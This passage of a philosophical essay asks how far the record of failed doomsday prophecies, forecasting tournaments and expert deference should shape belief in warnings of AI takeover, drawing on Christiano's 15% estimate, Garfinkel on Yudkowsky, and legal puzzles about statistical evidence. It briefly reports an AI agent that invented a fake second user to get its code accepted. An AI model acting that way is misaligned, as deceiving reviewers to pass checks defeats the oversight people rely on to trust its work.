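The fear of trains looks foolish now. Victorian doctors speculated in medical journals about an invisible epidemic of "railway madness", and some by-laws put insane passengers in a separate carriage. But expecting a few violent passengers is a much smaller claim than predicting the end of humanity. The fear of electricity was partly justified, since New York's overhead wires killed people, including a lineman who died in public view.

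The collider is the only one of the five cases in which someone clearly predicted that the Earth would be destroyed. A man in Hawaii sued in 2008 to stop the collider, citing a minor in physics and a career in nuclear medicine. CERN, the laboratory that built it, answered with a safety case that leading physicists endorsed. People could have relied on those experts without judging the physics themselves. They can't do the same with AI, because Hinton, Russell and other prominent researchers are among those giving the warning.

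A tally of failed warnings can also mislead because it includes warnings that didn't come true because people acted on them. Y2K is an example. Programmers had stored years as two digits, which would have caused errors in their software in the year 2000. They worked on the problem for over a decade, and governments spent billions on repairs. Then almost nothing went wrong, and many people decided the danger had been imaginary.

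There are hardly any cases in which experts wrongly predicted that a technology would cause extinction. This removes most of the bad record that Guo's remark suggests, but it doesn't give AI warnings a good record. It also doesn't rule out Mueller's examples, since Hans Morgenthau was an expert when he thought nuclear war was coming.

In a passage of *Memetic Judo #1*, an online guide to answering people who dismiss AI risk, Will Petillo proposes a class that gives nearly the opposite result. He leaves out religious prophecies and includes only dangers that many relevant experts believed in. Of the four he lists, he considers one, mass starvation from population growth, a false prediction. He considers the other three, the hole in the ozone layer, climate change and nuclear war, real dangers that people averted or mostly averted by acting on the warnings. He concludes that expert warnings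 are usually right and that humanity is still here because it listened.

Petillo's four cases, which he says he recalled from memory, are a weak sample. The most revealing is nuclear war. Mueller treats the decades of peace as evidence that the alarm was false, while Petillo credits cooperation and mentions several terrifying near misses. They agree about what happened but disagree about what would have happened if nobody had been afraid, and counting warnings can't settle that disagreement.

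### The reference class problem

Mueller and Petillo face a general problem with probability. Every case belongs to many classes, and the outcome we want to predict may be common in one and rare in another. A fifty-year-old man who smokes and swims every day belongs to three such classes. Different shares of fifty-year-olds, smokers and daily swimmers will die in the next ten years, and none of these shares is simply the probability that he will.

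The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this reference class problem is a difficulty for everyone, though people usually treat it as one for frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens in a class. In his view, any theory of probability that gives real guidance about what to believe must specify which facts about a case to use, and the theories that escape the problem do so by giving no such guidance. He suggests that all probability is really conditional. The man has one chance of dying given that he smokes and another given that he swims, and the two are consistent. But Hájek concedes that this does not settle which probability to act on.

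Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. For the smoker who swims, that might be smokers of his age who exercise, if someone has studied enough of them. The advice helps very little with Christiano. The narrowest class would be something like warnings from people who build or study AI about an AI takeover, and most of those warnings have not reached their deadlines. A wider class has more settled cases, but only because it includes warnings from people who were talking about comets, scripture or Japan.

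A defender of the record can reply that several imperfect classes may agree, so there is no need to find the one correct class. If the smoker's risk of dying is below 5% in every class anyone can think of, an insurer needn't worry much about which to use. Religious prophets, scholars who predicted a nuclear war and technologists who promised a transformed world by a certain date reasoned differently about different things, and most of them were wrong. It would be surprising if their record had no bearing on the next dramatic prediction.

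This is a good reply and the best reason to let the record count for something. But agreement among the classes is weaker evidence if they share a flaw, as in Kelly's example of philosophers who all learned a view from the same teachers. Counting averted disasters as false alarms would bias every class in the same direction. Also, nobody survives to record a correct warning of extinction, so, as *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* points out, people will find only failed warnings of extinction in their past, however dangerous the world is. A commenter there objects that once we have counted the past catastrophes, we learn nothing more from our own survival about how common they are. The point also doesn't apply to failed warnings of disasters that would have left survivors.

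The classes also agree only in suggesting that most dramatic warnings fail, which could mean a failure rate of 85% or of 99.99%. In September, Christiano put the chance of a takeover within three years at 15%, so he too thought it probably wouldn't happen. Someone who wants to use the record against him must show that such warnings come true much less often than about one time in seven, and the skeptics' examples can't show that without a count.

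People who warn about AI often reject every comparison with past warnings by saying that AI is different in kind from anything before it. Skeptics are right to be suspicious of this. If sufficient intelligence can overcome any obstacle by definition, no past case could ever count against the warning. Historians can't agree on what ended slavery even with archives to study, so we should doubt anyone who deduces the future from a concept. Still, some technologies really are different, and a warner can name a difference that people can check. For example, Christiano thinks that AI may soon do AI research by itself, whereas trains never designed better trains, and people will be able to see whether he is right.

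### The records of individual people

A person's own predictions avoid some of these difficulties. They come from the same mind as the new warning, and often concern the same subject. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, used this kind of evidence in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), soon after Yudkowsky had written as if AI were virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel's examples include these:

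- In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, and thought that it would lead to extinction by default.
- In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he pictured a few programmers with a modest amount of computing power making a sudden breakthrough in a basement. Progress has since depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data.
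- By the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%, on the strength of arguments that in Garfinkel's view still had important gaps.

Garfinkel calls the list cherry-picked and says that a complete survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He notes that Hanson also got something wrong in the debate, when he praised a project that now looks like a dead end. Garfinkel concludes only that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimate more weight than that of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time, and he recommends reading Yudkowsky's arguments. Garfinkel's own estimate of existential risk from misaligned AI this century was in the low to middle single digits of percent, which he called extremely high.

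Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that people who never make big claims have no failures to list. In a new field, he wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought readers should correct for this and then take his general outlook more seriously than almost anyone else's. Garfinkel answered that having original ideas is different from giving reliable probabilities. Both can be right, since Yudkowsky's misses are a good reason to doubt that the risk is 99% but give little reason to think that it is negligible or that his ideas aren't worth studying.

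The last example on the list is especially relevant to someone who has read an argument and found it convincing. Yudkowsky's early case for AI risk relied heavily on the assumption that AI would improve very suddenly. Readers who thought the case nearly decisive had overlooked what Garfinkel considers serious gaps, and many people in the field later moved away from that assumption. Their record is close to being evidence about a convinced reader's own judgment, because it concerns people who studied a detailed argument and were too sure of it. But it shows only that they overrated the argument, since nobody yet knows whether its conclusion was false.

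People who dismiss warnings have records too. In *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews revisits his 2015 article warning that speculation about AI was distancing the effective altruism movement from its aim of doing as much good as possible. He now finds it extremely obvious that he was wrong. He says the people who took AI seriously then shared no single forecast, only an openness to the possibility that it would matter enormously. Their record counts in favor of their judgment about AI's importance, but someone can correctly predict that a technology will be powerful and still be wrong that it will escape control.

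### What the tournament found

Isolated examples can mislead, so a better test is to have many people answer the same questions in advance and then check their answers. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did this in 2022 with 169 people, some of them experts on particular dangers and others superforecasters, who had proven records of accurate prediction. They forecast events over the next few years as well as the risk of catastrophe by 2100. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported how the participants had done.

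Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The figures below are the probabilities each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
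| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Jacob Steinhardt found a similar result in an earlier experiment that tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the superforecasters' guesses fell furthest below the scores AI systems reached. Machine learning researchers did better in the second year, but the superforecasters still guessed too low.

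In the tournament, participants who were more worried about AI were neither clearly better nor clearly worse at predicting the next few years than those who were less worried. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, which covered AI and other subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute also compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI, and found only correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant.

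Skeptics therefore can't use these records to claim that good forecasters have seen through the warnings, nor can warners claim that the skeptics' mistakes about mathematics tests prove them wrong about extinction. The evidence is limited, because there were only 38 questions and only some of them concerned AI. Someone who is good at predicting test scores could also be bad at predicting what a superhuman system would do. More of the questions will have answers in 2030.

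Two simple methods, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue, did better than the typical individual forecaster. They did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. Dismissing every prophet of doom works for the same reason. A person who always predicts that the world won't end this year will have an excellent record, and that record will look just as good in the last year before a catastrophe. On the AI tests, where scores rose quickly, a forecast of no change would have been badly wrong.

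Another study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, examined why informed people disagree so much about the danger. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people, with mostly superforecasters in the skeptical group and only experts in the concerned group. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for the questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds the most, but neither group moved much toward the other. One of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the gap of about twenty percentage points by only about one point.

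The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon things could go badly wrong. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics doubted were much use for predicting the future.

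## The view that hearers who cannot judge an argument should not rely on it

A hearer who has no general objection to long theoretical arguments can still ignore one because she doesn't trust her ability to judge it. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander (2013) describes how he came to do this in one subject. Cegłowski recognized himself in the essay.

When he was young, Alexander read pseudohistory such as Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*. Velikovsky seemed so clearly right that Alexander hardly bothered to look for rebuttals. When he did read some, they seemed so devastating that he couldn't believe he had fallen for the book. The replies to the rebuttals then convinced him just as completely, and he changed his mind several more times as he read further responses from each side.

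He stopped being swayed by Velikovsky after reading other cranks. Some of them argued almost as well, but their theories contradicted each other. Noah's Flood can't be a distorted memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. So some of the arguments he had found unanswerable had to be wrong, and he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He didn't want to spend thirty years studying the Near East, so he decided to accept what archaeology professors believe. If someone now gives him a good argument that the early Bronze Age was nothing like the usual account, he will agree that it makes complete sense but won't change his mind.

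Bayes' rule supports most of this. If false arguments about ancient history convince him as often as true ones, then being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1, and he should keep his original probability. But he also says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the argument was right, which doesn't follow. If he gave the theory a 5% chance before he heard the argument, he should still give it 5% afterward.

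The source of the arguments also matters. In the comments, the writer Gwern Branwen imagined someone who holds as many false beliefs as true ones but hears nine true arguments for every false one. She would do better to believe everything she hears, even though she can't tell the true arguments from the false. Another commenter doubted that anyone in such an environment would end up with so many false beliefs. The case is far-fetched, but it shows that a hearer who can't judge an argument can still learn something from who is making it.

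Alexander learned something about his own judgment that hearers can't learn about theirs directly from the record of failed prophecies. Anyone can try the same test by reading the best case for expecting an AI takeover and then the best case against it. A reader who finds each case unanswerable until she reads the other is a bounded hearer on this subject, meaning that she lacks the time or knowledge to tell whether a long technical argument is sound.

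Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most subjects. He gives up only on notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks people who never learn this helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but he admits that they are also the only ones who can find out that something everybody takes for granted is false.

### Checking part of an argument

A commenter called celandine13 once thought much as Alexander did, but came to believe that judging strange claims isn't so hard. When she was confused about AI, she read papers and textbooks and talked to friends who did AI research. She still didn't fully understand the subject, but she knew far more than before. She can tell a proof from hand-waving, and a study of 15 people from one of 15,000. She also knows that a claim that depends on five hypotheses is less likely to be true than a claim that depends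 on one.

A reader without expertise can check parts of Christiano's argument. She can find out whether AI systems produced the mathematical results he cites, or read about the agent that invented a second user to get its code accepted. She can also see that the argument needs all four premises. If she gives each one a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is only about 24%. But these checks do little to answer the harder question of whether training gives AI systems lasting aims that nobody intended.

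People can also be too sure of their own checks, and experiments are a better guide to how well they judge arguments than their own impressions are. One commenter knew people with doctorates in science who sounded as self-aware as celandine13 and thought global warming was a hoax. By contrast, another commenter, Chris Hallquist, found that after he had read enough replies and counter-replies between creationists and their critics, it became clear to him who was right. Alexander answered that evolution is a special case, because experts have answered creationists point by point, whereas historians rarely bother with pseudohistory.

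Thorough checking takes much longer. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who had already written an introductory book on neural networks, set aside a few weeks to decide what he thought about the danger from superintelligent AI. Nielsen (2023) explains in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* that it took several months of reading, thinking and talking to people, more than thirty of whom he thanks by name. Most people don't have that much time or that many people to consult. Nielsen came to believe the risk was large enough to take very seriously, but he had no strong view about how large it was and still didn't know what to do about it.

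Nielsen had also reasoned from something like the base rate. As a teenager he worried about nuclear war, overpopulation and the hole in the ozone layer. In his twenties he noticed that many of the direst predictions hadn't come true, sometimes because people had largely solved the problem. For decades he expected unforeseen progress to solve the problem of AI too, but by 2023 he thought the danger was getting rapidly worse. His earlier optimism was a reasonable place to start, but he had to look at AI itself to learn that this problem was going differently from the others.

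### Letting experts decide

Most people believe many things for which they have no evidence of their own. The philosopher John Hardwig believes that smoking causes lung cancer, though he has never studied the question. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that his belief is rational because he has good reason to think that someone else has good reason to believe it.

Hardwig struggled with first-year calculus and suspects that he could never follow the evidence for relativity. If he judged everything for himself, his beliefs would be cruder and less reliable than if he trusted experts. He concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A layperson can raise objections, but must let the experts decide whether those objections are good.

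Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes an article in particle physics with 99 authors. They and their colleagues went through more than two million photographs to find and measure 47 events, and many of the authors would not have known how the others arrived at a given number. The four premises about AI also span several fields (machine learning, computer security, competition between companies and the behavior of governments), so an expert on one premise is a layperson on some of the others.

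Hardwig allows a layperson to reject an expert who is biased, is lying or has given in to pressure from colleagues. He thinks such personal objections matter more for laypeople than for other experts, who can test the argument itself and will eventually discover the bias. Yudkowsky could agree that a hearer with limited ability to judge the argument has good reason to care about such faults. But Hardwig's examples are all faults of the particular expert. Sounding like other people who were wrong is a weaker reason to distrust an expert.

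Michael Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, compares three strategies that an ordinary person could use in a public controversy:

- Credulity: find out what most experts believe, and believe it too.
- Skepticism: suspend judgment immediately.
- Critical Thinking: weigh the arguments and evidence for oneself, giving no weight to who endorses them.

Huemer thinks laypeople should rely on experts who agree, for the same reason that we should use the more accurate of two instruments. If one instrument is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, and we can use only one, we should use the first, even if the second is our own eyes. A layperson who weighs the evidence herself gains nothing if she reaches the experts' conclusion, and if she disagrees with them, she is probably the one who is wrong. Where experts disagree, he recommends suspending judgment, because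 a question they haven't been able to settle is probably too hard for her as well.

Huemer also describes a student who has taken a course in critical thinking and studied moral philosophy thoroughly. The student tells his professor that a certain theory is correct, but the professor would hardly adopt it on his word. Huemer asks why the student should rely on his own method if it isn't reliable enough for the professor. The same question applies to someone who has just read a long argument about AI and found it convincing. Unless she has reason to think she is the better judge, her own verdict shouldn't change her mind much more than the same verdict from an equally capable friend who had read it.

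One compromise is to use both instruments. If they make independent errors and we start at 50%, two positive readings raise the probability to about 86%. If the better instrument reads positive and the worse one negative, the probability is about 73%. The worse instrument therefore never changes which answer is more likely, but it changes how sure we should be. Huemer thinks this gain is too small to be worth the risk, because people tend to give their own impressions too much weight. His worry is fair if a person needs only the more likely answer. With AI risk, the size of the probability matters too, since disaster is unlikely at both 2% and 20% but ten times as likely at 20%.

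The case for deferring also assumes that experts judge much better than other people. Mizrahi disputes this in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, citing evidence that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts have much the same biases. The experts' poor forecasts of AI in the tournament give his doubt some support, though the superforecasters' were worse. Evidence that experts judge badly is a reason to be less confident in general, but it doesn't show that a layperson would judge better.

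### Letting an authority's belief replace one's own reasons

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski defends preemption, the view that a hearer should replace her own reasons with an expert's opinion rather than just give that opinion a lot of weight. If a dermatologist says that a mole is harmless, the patient shouldn't still treat its dark color as a sign of danger, because the dermatologist has already taken the color into account. Zagzebski models this on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. In her view, a hearer is justified in deferring this way if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to end up with beliefs that survive her own reflection by believing what the authority believes.

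Yudkowsky's principle can be right for hearers who can judge an argument while preemption is right for those who can't. Worsnip's *Deference to Experts* gives the example of people without technical training who try to work out from raw climate data whether humans are warming the planet. They make a mistake by trying, even if they happen to get the right answer.

According to the Social Science Research Council, the philosopher Thomas Grundmann's book *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* explains preemption through higher-order evidence. On this account, a layperson who learns that an expert has judged the question is no longer in a position to use her own reasons, even if they are good, much like Christensen's puzzle-solver after the news about the drug.

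Zagzebski also accepts that a hearer has the same reason to adopt an authority's belief whatever that belief is. Critics think this is a problem when the authority says something absurd. If a doctor who has always given sensible advice suddenly tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, the patient should stop trusting her. Worsnip reports that Jennifer Lackey uses such cases to argue that a hearer's own reasons must keep some role. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey also objects that experts who prey on those who trust them can easily exploit a patient who has put her own reasons aside. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) criticizes preemption as a "Hobbesian approach", after Hobbes, who wanted people to hand over their power to a sovereign.

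Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, defends the principle even for outrageous claims. He thinks laypeople shouldn't use their own reasons about a subject against an expert on it, so a claim's sounding outrageous to them is not in itself a reason to reject it. This is plausible for modern physics, where many claims sound absurd to anyone who hasn't studied it. Laypeople may still use reasons from outside the subject, such as evidence that the expert is lying or has often been wrong. The pills are a hard case for him, but a patient can recognize the danger with only the medical knowledge everyone has.

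Many people dismiss warnings about AI because a machine takeover sounds like science fiction. On Grundmann's view, a layperson can't discount an expert's warning for that reason. She can still use a record of failed warnings to decide whether the speaker is an authority, but only if the record bears on his reliability. Worsnip also notes that the objection about absurd claims is weaker when nearly all experts agree, because it is hard to think of a case where most real experts say something obviously absurd. Experts disagree about AI risk, so a hearer can't use preemption to decide which of them to believe.

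### Choosing between experts who disagree

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice could reasonably trust one expert more than another while remaining a novice. He lists five kinds of evidence:

1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals' views
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. what other experts think of their competence, including their formal credentials
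4. their interests and biases
5. their past track records

A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's technical claims are true or how strongly they support the conclusion, but she can watch the experts debate. If one expert answers every point her opponent makes, and the opponent never answers hers, that is some evidence that the first expert knows more. Goldman warns that quick and smooth replies are a much less reliable sign, because skilled debaters can give them without knowing the subject.

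By this test the people who warn about AI do fairly well. Nielsen looked for work arguing that AI's risks are of an ordinary kind and found none as deep as the best books on the other side, though he recommends three shorter pieces. The replies he saw were often little more than ridicule. But he points out that "the sky is not falling" isn't an obvious subject for a serious book, so worried people may write more. He was also writing in 2023, before much of the current debate.

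The warners do worse when critics ask how exactly a catastrophe would happen. An AI investor complained to Nielsen that they never describe this in convincing detail. Nielsen thinks they have good reasons to be vague. A workable plan for destroying humanity would be dangerous to publish, and a plan that a person can describe in detail doesn't require superhuman intelligence. These reasons excuse the warners, but a false warning would probably be just as vague, so a novice can't learn much from the vagueness.

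It seems natural to go with the larger number of experts, but Goldman shows that extra experts sometimes add nothing. Suppose that X and Y both believe a hypothesis H. The likelihood ratio of their both believing it is a product of two ratios:

[P(X believes H | H is true) ÷ P(X believes H | H is false)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is false)]

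If Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, and Y's belief adds no support. It adds support only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. Suppose X accepts 60% of true hypotheses of this kind and 20% of false ones, so her belief has a likelihood ratio of 3. If Y repeats 80% of what X believes, true or false, the second ratio is 80% ÷ 80% = 1, and the combined ratio is still 3. But if Y checks X's reasons and agrees with 90% of her true beliefs and 45% of her false ones, the second ratio is 2, and the combined ratio is 6.

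Worsnip reports Lackey's reply that experts are rarely mere followers, since they do at least some checking of each other's work. This is true of AI researchers too, so their agreement should count as some evidence. But they often work for the same few companies, and they can't check a prediction of an AI takeover the way a chemist can repeat an experiment.

Counting experts also works only if most of them agree, and Nielsen found that experts disagreed enormously about whether AI threatens humanity's existence within a few decades. He contrasts this with time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks in relativity. It is at least as strange as anything people say about AI, but the evidence settled it quickly and no serious physicist now disputes it.

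The estimates already mentioned give an idea of the spread:

| Who gave the estimate | What they estimated | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paul Christiano, September 2026 | AI takeover within three years | 15% |
| Ben Garfinkel, 2022 | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century | Low to middle single digits |
| Concerned group in the adversarial collaboration | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
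| Skeptical group in the adversarial collaboration | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |

The two groups in the collaboration gave estimates that differ by a factor of more than 160. The groups were too small to replace a survey of AI researchers. Christiano's estimate covers a far shorter period than the others, which makes it more alarming than the figure suggests. But the table is enough to rule out a consensus that the danger is negligible or that it is overwhelming.

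Credentials don't settle the matter either. Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Hinton is among the best-known people warning about AI, but in 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published a reply to such fears called *Don't Fear the Terminator*. A prize for building neural networks is also weak evidence of how well the winner can predict what companies and governments will do. Worsnip uses Nathan Ballantyne's term "epistemic trespassing" for claiming authority outside one's own field of expertise. Hinton risks this when he talks about politics, as does Mueller, a political scientist, when he talks about AI.

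Interests and biases are easier for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports funded by nonprofits, 38% reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies. With AI there are possible biases on both sides. Investors and companies make money if people think the technology is safe, but talk of its enormous power can also attract customers. Christiano's work at his nonprofit gives him a reason to think the danger matters, but a warning that companies like OpenAI could lose control of their products doesn't make the foundation on whose board he sits look good. Such facts can give a hearer reason to distrust a particular speaker, but they don't clearly favor one side.

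Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. Novices need experts because they can't judge the experts' claims themselves, but a claim that only experts can judge now may be easy for anyone to judge later. An ordinary person in 2001 couldn't have said whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone outside there that day will know. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, people can tell that she is an expert without learning any astronomy.

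AI forecasters have begun to build records of this kind. The tournament gives a novice some reason to trust the experts over the superforecasters on how fast AI will advance, but not on how likely a catastrophe is. Christiano could earn a record from his forecast of automated AI research. But if his prediction of a takeover comes true, people will find out too late to use his record.

Goldman calls his result "decidedly mixed". Others are more pessimistic. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that novices can't reliably reach a better justified judgment by assessing the reliability of experts who disagree, and Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, also thinks the public isn't equipped to settle such disagreements. For AI risk, they seem largely right. Goldman's evidence helps a novice recognize a few people who aren't worth listening to, but it doesn't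 show which of the leading experts is correct.

### From "I cannot judge this" to the base rate

A hearer who has given up on judging the argument may think she should now go by how often doomsayers have been right. This is class-based discounting, or believing a claim less because of the group its speaker belongs to. But when Alexander gave up on judging ancient history, he turned to the professors instead of estimating how often people with strange theories of the Bronze Age turn out to be right. Both methods count against Velikovsky, so Alexander's choice made no difference. They also agree about the man who sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider.

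On AI risk, deferring to experts conflicts with discounting doomsayers. Hinton and Russell are leading experts, so the first method gives a hearer a reason to take the danger more seriously. They are also predicting disaster, so the second gives her a reason to take it less seriously. Being unable to judge the argument doesn't help her choose between the methods, and if she always chooses the one that supports what she already thought, she isn't deferring to anyone.

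Relying on the base rate requires an opinion about which class Christiano belongs to, which weakens the case skeptics could make that it is the humbler choice because it requires no opinion about AI. To group him with religious prophets, a hearer has to think that his reasoning shares whatever made theirs unreliable, and she can't easily know this if she can't judge his reasoning. The argument from history is also an argument, and a bounded hearer should ask whether it would sound just as convincing if it were wrong. It is shorter and easier to follow than the argument for AI risk, but the missing counts and averted disasters are easy to overlook.

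The record of past doomsayers can still lower a hearer's trust in experts. If scientists who warned of disasters in their own fields had usually exaggerated, she would have good reason to discount such a warning, even from Hinton. She would need enough cases like Hans Morgenthau's prediction of nuclear war to show a pattern. She can learn much less from the failures of people with no relevant expertise.

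Deferring to experts can also go badly wrong. A law student who commented on the repost of *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* had been studying the history of eugenics in America, where nearly everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for compulsory sterilization. Only one justice, Pierce Butler, dissented when the Supreme Court upheld it in *Buck v. Bell*. A layperson who distrusted clever arguments might have sided with Butler, while one who deferred to the experts of the time would have accepted sterilization. We remember this case because the experts were wrong, so it doesn't show how often experts are wrong.

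If the experts disagree and the hearer can't tell who is right, Huemer would have her suspend judgment. That is different from believing that nothing will happen, and it doesn't give her a number, which she may need to decide, for instance, how much to spend on safety. A simple average of the estimates from the two groups in the collaboration is about 10%. The geometric mean of their odds, which gives more influence to the very low estimate, yields about 1.7%. She may have no good way to choose between these methods, but even 1.7% is 170 times the 0.01% she would get by assuming that 9,999 out of 10,000 warnings of doom are false.

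## The view that statistics about a class are the wrong evidence for dismissing a claim

Suppose someone did the missing count and found that 99 out of 100 warnings of doom had failed. A critic who dismissed Christiano because of that figure alone might still seem to be doing something wrong. Courts are similarly reluctant to find against someone because of a statistic about a group, even when they would do so on the word of a witness who is more likely to be mistaken. Several philosophers have tried to explain this reluctance, and their explanations may also show what, if anything, is wrong with dismissing a warning because of the class it belongs to.

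### The rodeo, the bus and the taxi

Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, imagines a rodeo with 1,000 people in the seats, of whom only 499 paid. The organizers issued no tickets, and nobody can say whether a particular spectator paid or climbed over the fence. The probability that he didn't pay is 0.501. A plaintiff in a civil case normally has to show only that a claim is more likely true than false, so the organizers ought to win a suit against him. But they could then sue everyone else on the same grounds and collect 1,000 admission fees, although 499 people had already paid.

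This seems plainly unjust, yet a court would be slightly more accurate if it found against everybody, with 499 wrong verdicts, than if it found for everybody, with 501. Cohen blames the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to one, and he wants courts to use a different kind of probability that doesn't obey it. Most later explanations keep ordinary probability and attribute the problem to some other fault in the evidence.

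The problem remains even when the probability is much higher than 0.501. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, discuss a stadium where only ten of a thousand spectators bought tickets. The chance that a given spectator is a gatecrasher is 99%, but it still seems wrong to convict him on that basis. A video of him climbing the fence would be enough, even if it left the same 1% of doubt.

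The figure for the stadium is statistical evidence, which comes only from how common something is in a class, while the video is individualized evidence, which depends on the facts of the particular case.

Martin Smith's *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* describes the real lawsuit behind many of these examples. In 1941 a woman in Winthrop, Massachusetts, swerved into a parked car to avoid an oncoming bus, which didn't stop. She sued the only company that ran a bus line on that street. The courts ruled against her because the evidence showed at most that the "mathematical chances" somewhat favored her claim.

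In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Thomson (1986) replaces the bus with a taxi. The victim can't tell what color it was, but six out of ten taxis in town that night belonged to Red Cab, so the probability that Red Cab was responsible is 0.6. In Thomson's murder case, two men who don't know of each other's plans fire shotguns at the same victim. One fires 95 pellets and the other fires five, and a single pellet kills the victim. The probability that it came from the first man's gun is 0.95, but most people would be uncomfortable convicting him of murder.

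Courts accept eyewitness testimony much more readily than statistics. They will typically not hold the Blue Bus Company liable for an accident just because it owns 70% of the buses in the area, but they will if an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time says that the bus was one of the company's. Enoch and colleagues set up the two cases so that the chance of a mistake is the same. In Smith's version, the company owns 90% of the buses, and the court still prefers the witness's testimony, although she is probably right less than 90% of the time.

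A critic who dismisses Christiano's warning because of the share of similar warnings that have failed is using the same kind of evidence as the driver in Winthrop, who relied on the company's share of the traffic. Reading Christiano's argument and finding a mistake in it would be more like having a witness.

### A causal connection

Thomson suspects that the evidence in the taxi case seems inadequate to people because it lacks a causal connection to what it is meant to prove. If a witness says the taxi looked red, its being red would explain why it looked that way to him. The connection can also run through a common cause. Suppose a red cab hit a parked car four blocks farther on, soon after the accident, and its driver seemed drunk. His drunkenness would explain both crashes. The figure of six in ten has no such connection with the accident.

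By this test, some records of failure are individualized evidence. Garfinkel's list of Yudkowsky's early forecasts resembles the second crash, because a habit of overconfidence could explain both the old mistakes and a mistake in his later warnings. Mueller's list isn't individualized evidence against Christiano unless somebody can point to a fault he shares with Hans Morgenthau or the British prime minister.

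Thomson accepts that individualized evidence, such as an eyewitness's testimony, can be less reliable than a good statistic. She says it is very hard to explain why we should want the causal connection anyway.

### Whether a true warning would have met the same response

Enoch and colleagues answer with an idea from the theory of knowledge. A man holds a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. The organizers have drawn the winner, but he hasn't heard the result. He can be almost certain that he has lost, yet most people would say he doesn't know it. A woman with a ticket in another lottery looks up the winning numbers in a newspaper and doesn't find hers. Newspapers make mistakes, so suppose there is also a one-in-a-million chance that she has won. Most people would say she knows that she has lost.

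If her ticket had won, the newspaper would very probably have printed its number, and she wouldn't believe that she had lost. He would have held the same belief either way. Enoch and colleagues call a belief sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it if it had been false. A verdict based on the Blue Bus Company's market share is insensitive, because the company would still own 70% of the buses if another company's bus had caused the accident. In that case, a reasonably good witness would probably have given different testimony.

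Someone who believes there will be no AI takeover only because earlier prophets of doom were wrong would be just as unworried if a takeover were coming, because those prophets would still have been wrong. Their record would look much the same whether or not Christiano is right, though more of their warnings might have come true if societies were generally bad at restraining dangerous technology.

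A person who reads the argument may do better than one who relies on the record of past doomsayers. If she rejects the aims premise after studying how AI systems behave, she might have accepted it had they behaved differently. But if she would have found fault with any argument for a catastrophe, reading this one hasn't helped her. A believer's view can also be insensitive to the truth. The visitors in robes would have convinced Cegłowski's householder whether or not a UFO was coming.

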